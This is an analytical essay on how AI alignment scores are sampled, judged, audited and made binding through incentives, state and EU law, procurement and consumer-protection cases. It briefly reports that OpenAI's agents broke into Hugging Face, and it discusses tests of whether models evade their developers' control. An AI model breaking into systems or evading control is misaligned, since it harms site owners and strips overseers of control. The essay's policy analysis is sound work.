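A test based on a sample can pass a system that is below the required standard (a false pass) or fail one that meets it (a false fail). A false pass mostly harms the public, while a false fail mostly harms the developer and the customers who have to wait for a good product.

The refusal test shows how large these errors can be. With 300 questions and a 95% mark, a model passes if it wrongly answers no more than 15. Consider a model that wrongly answers 7% of such questions in the long run. On average it will make 21 errors in 300, but the number varies from draw to draw. The probability of exactly k errors is

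C(300, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(300 − k),

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. Adding up the results for k from 0 to 15 gives 0.103. The model breaks the 5% limit by a wide margin, yet it passes about one time in ten.

A model that wrongly answers only 4% meets the standard, but by the same calculation it makes 16 or more errors, and so fails, 15% of the time. A regulator who dislikes these odds can change the mark or the sample:

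| Test | False pass (true error rate 7%) | False fail (true error rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, at most 15 errors | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| 300 questions, at most 12 errors | 2.1% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 questions, at most 50 errors | 0.6% | 4.9% |

Tightening the pass mark from 15 errors to 12 cuts false passes to a fifth of their previous rate but nearly triples false fails. With a fixed number of questions, the regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Adding questions reduces both, but the extra questions have to be written, run and marked. They help least with models whose true error rate is close to the limit. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% passes the 300-question test 57% of the time, and a larger test only moves that figure closer to 50%.

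A model is also more likely to fail by chance when it has to pass several tests. If the 4% model has the same error rate on the questions it should answer, and the two results are independent, it fails at least one of the two refusal tests 28% of the time.

These figures treat the questions as independent draws from a very large pool. A tester who draws 300 questions from a bank of 500 covers most of the bank, so the result describes the bank more precisely than the table suggests. But a regulator wants to know how the model will answer users' questions, which don't come from the bank.

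### How retests help a failing model

The 7% model has a 10.3% chance of passing each attempt. If the developer may try five times with fresh questions and needs only one pass, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.103)^5, or about 42%. With ten attempts, it is 66%. The developer can get these odds by reapplying, without cheating or improving the model.

A developer that has repaired its model should be able to show it, so the regulator should allow retests but account for the number of attempts when setting the pass mark. Suppose it allows five attempts but accepts at most 12 errors in each. The 7% model then has about a 10% chance of passing at least once, the same as with a single attempt at the original mark. The 4% model, which would fail a single attempt at this stricter mark 42% of the time, passes at least once in 98.6% of cases. With the mark set this way, retests can make the system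 fairer to good models.

The regulator could also pool the results of the two attempts. If the model makes 21 errors on the first attempt and 15 on the second, it has made 36 errors in 600, or 6%, and fails. Pooling makes sense only if the model stayed the same between attempts. A developer that has changed the model will want the first result discarded, and the regulator should ask what it changed.

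The Hangzhou company, for example, passed on its second attempt after what its employee called "guessing and adjusting". Outsiders can't tell whether the model had become safer, the company had adapted it to the questions it expected, or the second attempt was lucky. GB/T 45654 sets no limit on attempts. Its monthly updates to the question bank make particular questions harder to memorise, but they also give companies that retake the test new questions, and so another chance to pass by luck.

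### Conduct too rare to show up in a sample

A pass mark that allows a 5% error rate would be unacceptable for some kinds of conduct, such as helping users to make biological weapons. For grave acts like this, the regulator will want no failures at all, but a model that has no failures in the test could still fail in use.

If a model fails at a true rate p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with zero failures at 95% confidence. For small p, this is very close to 3/n. No failures in 300 trials therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 100, and no failures in 1,000 shows that it is below about 1 in 330. Even if all 4,100 sessions of Anthropic's automated audit had been independent and without a failure, they could not have ruled out a rate of 1 in 1,400 at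 that confidence level.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 299,572 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 trials.

A computer can easily send 300,000 short prompts, but long sessions in which an agent uses tools are far more expensive. Marking 300,000 answers by hand, at two minutes each, would take 10,000 hours. The trials also have to be independent. Sending 300,000 slightly reworded versions of one prompt would mostly show how the model responds to that prompt.

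Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high, because a service that handled ten million relevant requests a day would still fail 100 times a day. Testers can look for rare failures more efficiently by attacking the model, and a failure under attack is good evidence of a weakness. But attacks aren't a random sample of requests, so their results can't establish how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. A licence can still require the model to withstand a stated set of attacks, because testers can check whether it does.

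### How an imperfect judge shifts the rate

So far the calculations have assumed that someone marks every answer correctly. In practice a judge, whether a person or a program, overlooks some bad answers and flags some good ones. Let p be the true share of bad answers, s the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The measured share of bad answers, m, is then on average

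m = s × p + f × (1 − p).

The model with a true score of 88 has a p of 12%. If the judge catches 75% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, then m = 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.0988, and the measured score is 90.1. With a perfect judge, this model would pass a 1,000-question test less than 3% of the time. With this judge, it passes more than half the time. Asking more questions would make the model wrongly pass even more often, because its measured score would vary less around 90.1, which is above the pass mark of 90.

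If the regulator knows s and f, it can reverse the formula to get a corrected estimate, p = (m − f) / (s − f), which in the example gives back the true 12%. To estimate s and f, the regulator needs people to mark a sample of the same answers carefully and compare their marks with the judge's. Those estimates are also subject to sampling error. If the judge caught 75 of 100 bad answers, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 83%. The markers may also disagree with one another, as they did over the severity of sycophantic answers in *The Granularity Gap*.

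GB/T 45654 requires the model to reach 90% under both the human check and the software check, so a lenient program isn't enough for the model to pass. However, a strict program can still cause it to fail, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy for either check.

Judge errors matter even more for rare conduct. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it produces about 300 false alarms in 300,000 trials, and people have to read them all before anyone can call the run clean. If the judge catches only 75% of true failures, a clean run of 300,000 trials supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 75,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

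### Faults in the scoring code

A tester can measure a judge's error rates, but some faults leave no trace in the reported numbers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied such faults in *Auditing the Audit*. They examined a common way of checking whether a benchmark measures what it should. The checker edits the test questions, sometimes in ways that should change the answer and sometimes in ways that shouldn't, and sees whether the score moves only when it should. They ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded each fault they found in their own code.

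One of the faults was in the code that scored CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The code treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model that almost always preferred the stereotype scored 0.99, which looks like near-perfect fairness. A regulator with a pass mark of 0.90 would have approved the model despite the bias the test was meant to detect.

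Several other faults were just as quiet:

- On two benchmarks, one type of edit to the questions never reached the part of the program that scored the model. An apparently steady score showed only that the model had seen the same question twice.
- A program that extracted answers from free text could read only 44% of them on one benchmark, and it counted the other 56% as wrong.
- The code that loaded another version of the same benchmark put the correct answers first, so a model with a habit of choosing the first option could get a perfect score.
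- While repairing an earlier fault, Li and colleagues introduced a new one. The scoring code looked for two particular words among the 50 that the model considered most likely to come next. When it found neither, it gave a default answer.

They also found that changing the demographic group in a question had no effect on one model's score. This result was correct but ambiguous, because the model could have been perfectly fair or just guessing. It scored 34% on questions with three options.

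Li and colleagues propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because they had not yet put two of the checks into practice. The study covers two small models, with 200 questions per benchmark, so it can't show how common such faults are elsewhere. It does show that competent researchers can produce numbers that are plausible and publishable but wrong, and that a repair can introduce a new fault.

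A related audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), looked for 15 kinds of failure. It sometimes identified a fault but could not measure how much the fault had changed the score, for instance because nobody could reconstruct the original configuration. In a licensing dispute, that would be a serious problem for both the developer and the regulator.

### Rules for a test that a developer can contest

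If a score is to cost a developer its licence, the regulator has to settle several matters before the test begins.

GB/T 45654 sets only a minimum number of questions ("no fewer than" 300 or 1,000). A tester who wants the model to pass can therefore keep adding questions until the running score reaches the pass mark, and then stop. The rule should fix the number and require someone other than the developer to draw the questions at random. It should also set out how to handle defective questions, because otherwise each side will claim defects only in the questions that went against it.

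The rule should limit how many times a developer can attempt the test, and say whether the results are pooled and what counts as a new model. The developer should have to declare every attempt, including those it abandoned, because the chance of a false pass depends on all of them.

A pass mark of 95% doesn't specify who must prove that a model meets or misses it, or with what confidence. Suppose the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model's true error rate on the refusal test is below 5%. The model can then make at most 8 errors on 300 questions, and it needs a true error rate of about 2% to have an 85% chance of passing. If instead the regulator must show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, it can reject the model only at 22 errors or more, and a model with a true error rate of 7% avoids rejection more than half the time. If the model makes 9 to 21 errors,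 neither side can prove its case.

The law has to decide who loses when a result falls in that range. For permission to launch, it seems reasonable to put the burden on the developer, who can pay for a larger test if the result is unclear. For a fine, the burden would more naturally fall on the regulator, as it usually does when an authority accuses a company of a breach. The same 15 errors could then justify withholding a licence without justifying a penalty. *Measuring what Matters* warns that without statistical tests, many apparent wins of one AI system over another could be due to chance. A system could also clear a pass mark by chance.

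The tester should keep the questions, the model's answers, every mark, the version and settings of the model, and the scoring code. An appeal body can then re-mark disputed answers, or run corrected code on the old answers, without running the model again. Li and colleagues would add a history of faults, recording how each one was found, which results it affected, what the wrong numbers would have led a reader to believe, whether it was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, and how much fixing it changed the score. A developer could use this record to show that its 88 should have been a 91, and the regulator could use it to show an error in the other direction, so the rule should also say how long after the test either of them may reopen the result.

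## Rewarding a good score without requiring it

A good alignment score can benefit a developer through public ratings, customers' preferences, insurance terms and protection in lawsuits. Before a regulator can revoke a licence over a failing score, it needs a fixed test, a pass mark it can defend and a procedure for disputes. Customers and insurers can manage without most of this because they don't have to prove a breach before buying another product or raising a premium.

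### Ratings, customers and insurers

Any reward for a good published rating comes from readers who prefer the higher-rated model, not from the testing firm. A developer can tolerate a poor rating if its customers care more about price or coding ability. Most readers accept the published figure because they can't rerun the test, but investors may want more information. A legal guide on Mondaq (2026) advises them to find out whether an AI company has commissioned an audit, what the auditor found and how the company responded.

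Large customers can ask for better evidence, such as transcripts or a trial on their own premises, but each has only a little money to offer. Suppose the hospital group that gives five points for a score of 90 also gives 0.4 points for every 1% a bidder takes off its price. The developer that scored 88 can make up the five points with a 12.5% discount, or $250,000 on a $2 million contract. Retraining a large model would probably cost far more. If 100 hospital groups used the same measure, the discounts would total $25 million, and retraining might become cheaper. So customers have much more influence when they agree on a test, even if none of them requires a good score.

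An insurer rewards a good score with a lower premium because it expects to pay out less. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of facing a $50 million claim, which costs the insurer $1 million a year on average. If models that score 90 cause half as many claims, the insurer can afford a discount of up to $500,000 a year. It can use any evidence that predicts claims, even a score that is a poor measure of alignment. But it needs a record of past claims to know what predicts them, and claims about older models may not be good evidence about the models now on sale.

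A developer with a score of 88 will stay there if reaching 90 costs more than the insurance discount it would earn. Insurance is also weak against the worst outcomes. If the policy pays at most $50 million, a disaster that does $5 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than an ordinary large lawsuit, so the premium gives the developer hardly any extra reason to prevent it. An insurer has more power if customers or the law require developers to carry cover, since its refusal then keeps the product off the market, but in that case the duty comes from the contract or the law.

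### What California enacted

Unlike the other rewards, protection from liability comes at the expense of injured people, who recover less. It could be worth a lot to developers. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

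California considered offering such protection in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from McNerney's office.

Under the law, AI auditors may choose to apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become "independent verification organizations". A verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to show their qualifications and name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency originally had until 1 January 2028 to write the admission criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, but a later executive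 order moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register.

No company has to hire these auditors. The statute expressly does not require an audit for developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California, and the state does not endorse the systems that auditors examine.

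The audits are also narrow in scope. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, went further. A late draft required the audit to assess whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, but the Legislature replaced this with the wording about controls.

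Under the earlier definition, an auditor might have had to decide whether the developer's score of 88 was good enough, but under the enacted one the auditor checks whether the developer has the procedures that state law requires and whether they work. The score could still matter, for example if the developer promised a 90 in its safety framework and state law requires it to follow that framework. A verification organisation may also offer other assessments and score models however it likes, but California has set no pass mark for it to apply.

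### What an audit is worth in court

Under the liability clause, if someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

So having had an audit doesn't determine whether a company wins or loses. The clause also refers only to whether an audit was performed, not to its result. A developer whose auditor found serious gaps has still had an audit, though the injured person's lawyer could presumably use the report to show that the developer knew about them. The clause also doesn't require the auditor to be a designated verification organisation.

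It does require "a standard identified under this chapter", but the enacted text doesn't establish who identifies a standard, by what criteria, or how a court should decide whether it applies to the case. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained about these omissions two weeks before the bill was signed. The agency must convene working groups to gather views on which standards to identify, but until somebody identifies one, it is hard to see what a defendant could rely on.

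The Alliance also wanted the law to rule out using the absence of an audit as independent proof of negligence. The Legislature went only part of the way, providing that failure to comply with a standard cannot by itself establish liability. The statute does not address whether a jury may count the lack of an audit against a company. If juries do, every cautious company could gradually start buying voluntary audits. The Alliance objects to this, while a supporter of audits would probably welcome it.

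The Mondaq guide says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it concedes that the clause's exact meaning is unclear. A more modest reading seems closer to the text. When the bill was first debated, the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful outside standards. If so, a good audit would have helped a defendant anyway, and SB 813 mainly settles that a judge should let the jury hear about it.

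### Protection for a shallow audit

The first version of the AI bill offered far more, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become one of the certifiers.

| Version of SB 813 | What the defendant needed | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate for the model or application, valid at the time of the injury | A defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
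| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The same certificate, but only the developer could use it | A presumption that the developer took due care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence |
| June 2026 | Nothing | No protection |
| Enacted in September 2026 | An audit under an identified standard | Relevant but not conclusive |

The committee's staff objected that the 2025 bill could leave the public worse off than no bill. A company that has to pay for the harm its carelessness causes has a reason to keep looking for defects. Once a certificate removes that liability, spending more on safety than the certificate requires saves the company nothing in court. If a lenient certifier's certificate gives the same protection as a strict one's, the company will choose the lenient certifier, and certifiers that compete for clients will lower their standards, which the staff called a "race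 to the bottom". In the staff's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because carelessness is not intentional misconduct. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate dangers, since knowing about them might make the misconduct look intentional.

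Supporters of the early bill saw the protection as the reason companies would cooperate. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the idea of limited protection for developers who make a genuine, documented effort to meet independent standards. That works only if the certifier can tell whether a documented effort is genuine. The committee's staff suggested that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of a "carrot" without immunity.

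The April 2025 amendments introduced the first safeguards. They weakened the defence to a presumption and limited it to developers, so a careless operator could no longer rely on the developer's certificate. The Attorney General also had to set baseline requirements for certifiers and rules on conflicts of interest. The enacted law keeps some of these safeguards in another form. An auditor seeking designation may not accept fees that depend on its findings, and the agency's procedures for removing an organisation must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. Most importantly, a court can examine the quality of an audit and give a superficial one little weight.

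These changes answer most of the objection, largely by shrinking the reward. The March 2025 bill would have encouraged developers to get a certificate much more than to deserve it. Under the enacted law, developers keep nearly all their reasons to be careful but gain little in court from an audit. The Legislature could have chosen a middle course by tying a presumption of due care to the depth of the audit. A developer would then get the presumption only if the auditor saw the raw test records and examined the same version of the model that caused the harm. A shallow audit would earn no presumption, but judges would have to learn to tell shallow audits from thorough ones.

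### The White House accord

The federal government has offered developers even less in return for good conduct, and has asked for no legal commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

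1. Internal controls that monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

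The accord mentions alignment but sets no score to reach. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that it has no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish what they find. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

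CNA (2026) reports that the White House announced dates on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance. CNA reports no penalty for missing a date.

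Deadlines are an improvement, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditor arrives up to a month before the company has minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. Because these standards are internal, each company may also be able to choose how strict they are. An auditor could then truthfully report that a company's controls operate as intended even if its standards are very low.

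The pledges that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally and to share information about risks. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* (2024) cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found that a year later the companies had made some progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity but had more to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. It isn't clear that the pledges caused this progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep to their commitments, only some explicitly said yes. The companies made the least progress on the promises that would have exposed them to outside scrutiny, and the accord's external audits are such a promise.

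### What incentives do well

The case for incentives is stronger than this record suggests, particularly while the tests are so unsettled. An insurer that discovers a flaw in a benchmark can stop using it at the next renewal, and a hospital group can change its bidding criteria for the next contract, but a legislature that wrote the benchmark into a statute might need years to change it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter from the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, that makes a similar argument for the bill. The letter argues that technical requirements in a statute risk becoming obsolete before anyone implements them.

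Incentives also work without agreement on one standard, since one customer can care about honesty and another about refusals. Mistakes do less harm, too. If a customer relies on a bad test, a good developer loses one sale, but a regulator that relies on the same test can shut the developer out of the market.

Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that California's repeated failure to require AI audits had more to do with missing rules for auditors than with a lack of interest in auditing. Voluntary audits let auditing firms develop their methods on paying clients before anyone's licence depends on the result. The Business Software Alliance would decide which uses of AI need outside verification before setting up auditors. That would avoid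 creating auditors for audits that nobody needs, but if a legislature waits for a mature profession before requiring audits, and companies wait for a requirement before buying them, the profession could take a long time to develop. Voluntary demand can get it started, provided that clients reward auditors who find problems instead of hiring the ones who find none.

Rewarding a good score works only if the people who pay the reward can see the score and have reason to believe it. They also need to care about the harm in question. A hospital group will pay to protect its patients' records, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers with biological weapons, because the victims would mostly be other people. The total reward also has to exceed what it costs the developer to improve, including the cost of launching late.

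### A pause that depended on competitors

The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a severe consequence for the company, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

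There is a serious argument for the change. If Anthropic pauses while an equally capable rival continues, the public gets the rival's model instead, and the danger may not fall, or may even rise if the rival is less careful. The objection is that a company is most tempted to cut corners when it is under pressure from competitors, so the new condition releases Anthropic from the pause when outsiders would most want it to hold. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". That slightly overstates the change, since a company with a clear lead might still pause. But Anthropic had written the pledge itself and could withdraw it without breaking any law or asking anyone's permission.

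A company might do this even if it sincerely wants to be safe. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 88 and could reach 90 by waiting six weeks. Reaching 90 would save each developer $20 million through cheaper insurance and fewer claims. If both wait, each loses $10 million in delayed sales. If only one waits, it loses $40 million in sales to the other. The table shows what the first developer gains or loses compared with both launching now.

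| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +$10 million | −$20 million |
| Developer launches now | +$40 million | 0 |

The developer does better by launching now, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both launch at 88 and each forgoes the $10 million it would have gained if both had waited. The reward would have to exceed $50 million for waiting to be the better choice in either case. The figures are invented, and real developers sometimes hold a model back, for instance because they fear for their reputation or expect to compete with the same rival many times. If the delay costs little or the rival is far behind, an ordinary incentive may be enough.

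Where it isn't, a developer can reasonably ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing of the most advanced models, and for the power to block or reverse the release of those that fall short. In the example, a rule of this kind that made both developers wait would leave each $10 million better off.

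## Making a score a duty in law or contract

The main American and European laws on advanced AI require developers to follow their own safety documents, assess risks or tell the truth about results. Unlike the standard behind China's filing regime, none of them sets a pass mark for a model's conduct. A score of 88 can still put a developer in breach of several of these laws, usually because the developer wrote down or advertised a better score.

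### State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) was the first American state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

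Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that scores below 90 on a named test of whether models evade control, then releases one that scored 88. SB 53 doesn't set that threshold, but it requires the company to comply with its own framework, which makes the threshold binding. An analysis for the California Legislature lists failure to comply with one's own framework as grounds for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The state's Attorney General would have to prove what the company promised, what the model scored and that the company released it, but not that 90 was the right threshold or that the model had hurt anyone.

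This works only for scores that a developer has tied to catastrophic risk. A framework under SB 53 doesn't have to cover sycophancy or everyday dishonesty, and the thresholds it must describe concern what a model can do, such as help with a weapon. A score for how a model behaves becomes binding only if the developer chooses to make it a condition of release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same structure. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the only part of the law that could have made a release unlawful even if the company followed its own rules.

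Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the audit as covering compliance with the law's framework requirements. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so an investigator could consult it long after release.

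In Illinois, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a structure that mirrors New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. So a hospital that bought the model that scored 88 could not sue under the Illinois act if the developer broke its own framework. The hospital would need the Attorney General to act, or a promise in its own contract.

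### Why the threshold may become vaguer

Once a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, it has a reason to promise only to "weigh the evidence", which it could do whatever the score. The Illinois audit doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework can truthfully report that the company complied.

The company can also keep its promise precise but lower the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could lower its threshold from 90 to 85, release the model the next day and publish the justification weeks later. The justification has some value because customers and journalists can read it, but the law doesn't require the reasons to be good.

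It is hard to tell whether developers are already doing this. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, but the reported reason was competition. A company can also revise a framework because it has learned that an old threshold was badly chosen. Legislators who punished every downward revision would discourage developers from correcting such mistakes.

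However, all three laws require the framework to cover certain topics and prohibit false or misleading statements. According to a second analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

The same amendments reduced California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier example, two rival developers could each reach 90 by waiting six weeks, but launching at 88 was worth up to $30 million more to a developer than waiting. A fine of $1 million, or even $3 million, would not change that decision. If a court treated each day on the market as a separate violation, however, 42 days at $1 million a day would make waiting the cheaper choice.

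### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act sets no score, but it allows an authority to question whether the developer's threshold was good enough. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

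The details are in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Most of the large American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show this in another adequate way.

The Code requires each signatory to define measurable tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, including loss of control over the model. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, so a signatory could use an alignment score to define them. The signatory must also state which level of risk it considers acceptable, allow a safety margin, and proceed with development or release only if the risk is acceptable. If a developer set a minimum score of 90 and its model scored 88, it would have to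 hold the model back or add safeguards and reassess it.

The signatory must let qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exemption is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but it gives developers less reason to help create more.

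The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model's source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For intentional or negligent breaches, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

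In principle, this makes vagueness a worse strategy under EU law than under California law. A developer that replaced its score of 90 with a promise to "weigh the evidence" would have a tier that nobody could measure, and the AI Office could treat that as a failure to assess the risk properly. However, the company itself decides what is "acceptable", and the Commission would have to explain why 85 was too low when neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum score. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to have produced a body of decisions on that question. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

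### Federal contracts and "unbiased AI"

A government can also make a score binding through its own purchasing, without passing a general law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which covers factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means not favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04.

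Agencies must write compliance with the principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they have to collect the vendor's acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask how the model was trained and how it scored on tests for bias. If a vendor breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The memorandum treats compliance as material to payment, so a vendor that lied about it might face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

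The principles are an odd basis for such a severe consequence, because the memorandum sets no test or pass mark. Two officials could read the same answers about immigration and disagree about whether the model was neutral. A vendor that scored 88 on a neutrality test would not know whether it had complied until an agency decided, and a new administration might decide differently. An agency could remove most of this uncertainty by naming the test, its version and a minimum score in the contract.

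Federal purchasing shows how quickly a large customer can impose a duty. OMB gave agencies three months to update their purchasing policies and didn't need a vote in Congress. But the duty covers only what agencies buy.

### Two companies that advertised a number

Consumer protection law can make a published score binding even if the company made no promise to any particular customer. If a company advertises a false or unsupported figure to sell its product, an authority can treat the advertisement as deceptive. The figures in the following two cases measured accuracy rather than alignment, but the law would apply in the same way to a false claim that a model breaks its instructions in only 2% of cases.

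Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's law on deceptive trade practices and alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, but did not publish a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must either disclose what such figures mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate them.

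A company needs to check almost 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a rate that low. A regulator can challenge the figure without running that test itself by asking the company for its evidence. If the company checked only a few thousand summaries, the claim fails.

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing, so part of the problem was that Workado advertised a result for one kind of text as if it applied to all kinds. An AI developer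 could make the same mistake by testing a model only in English and advertising the score worldwide.

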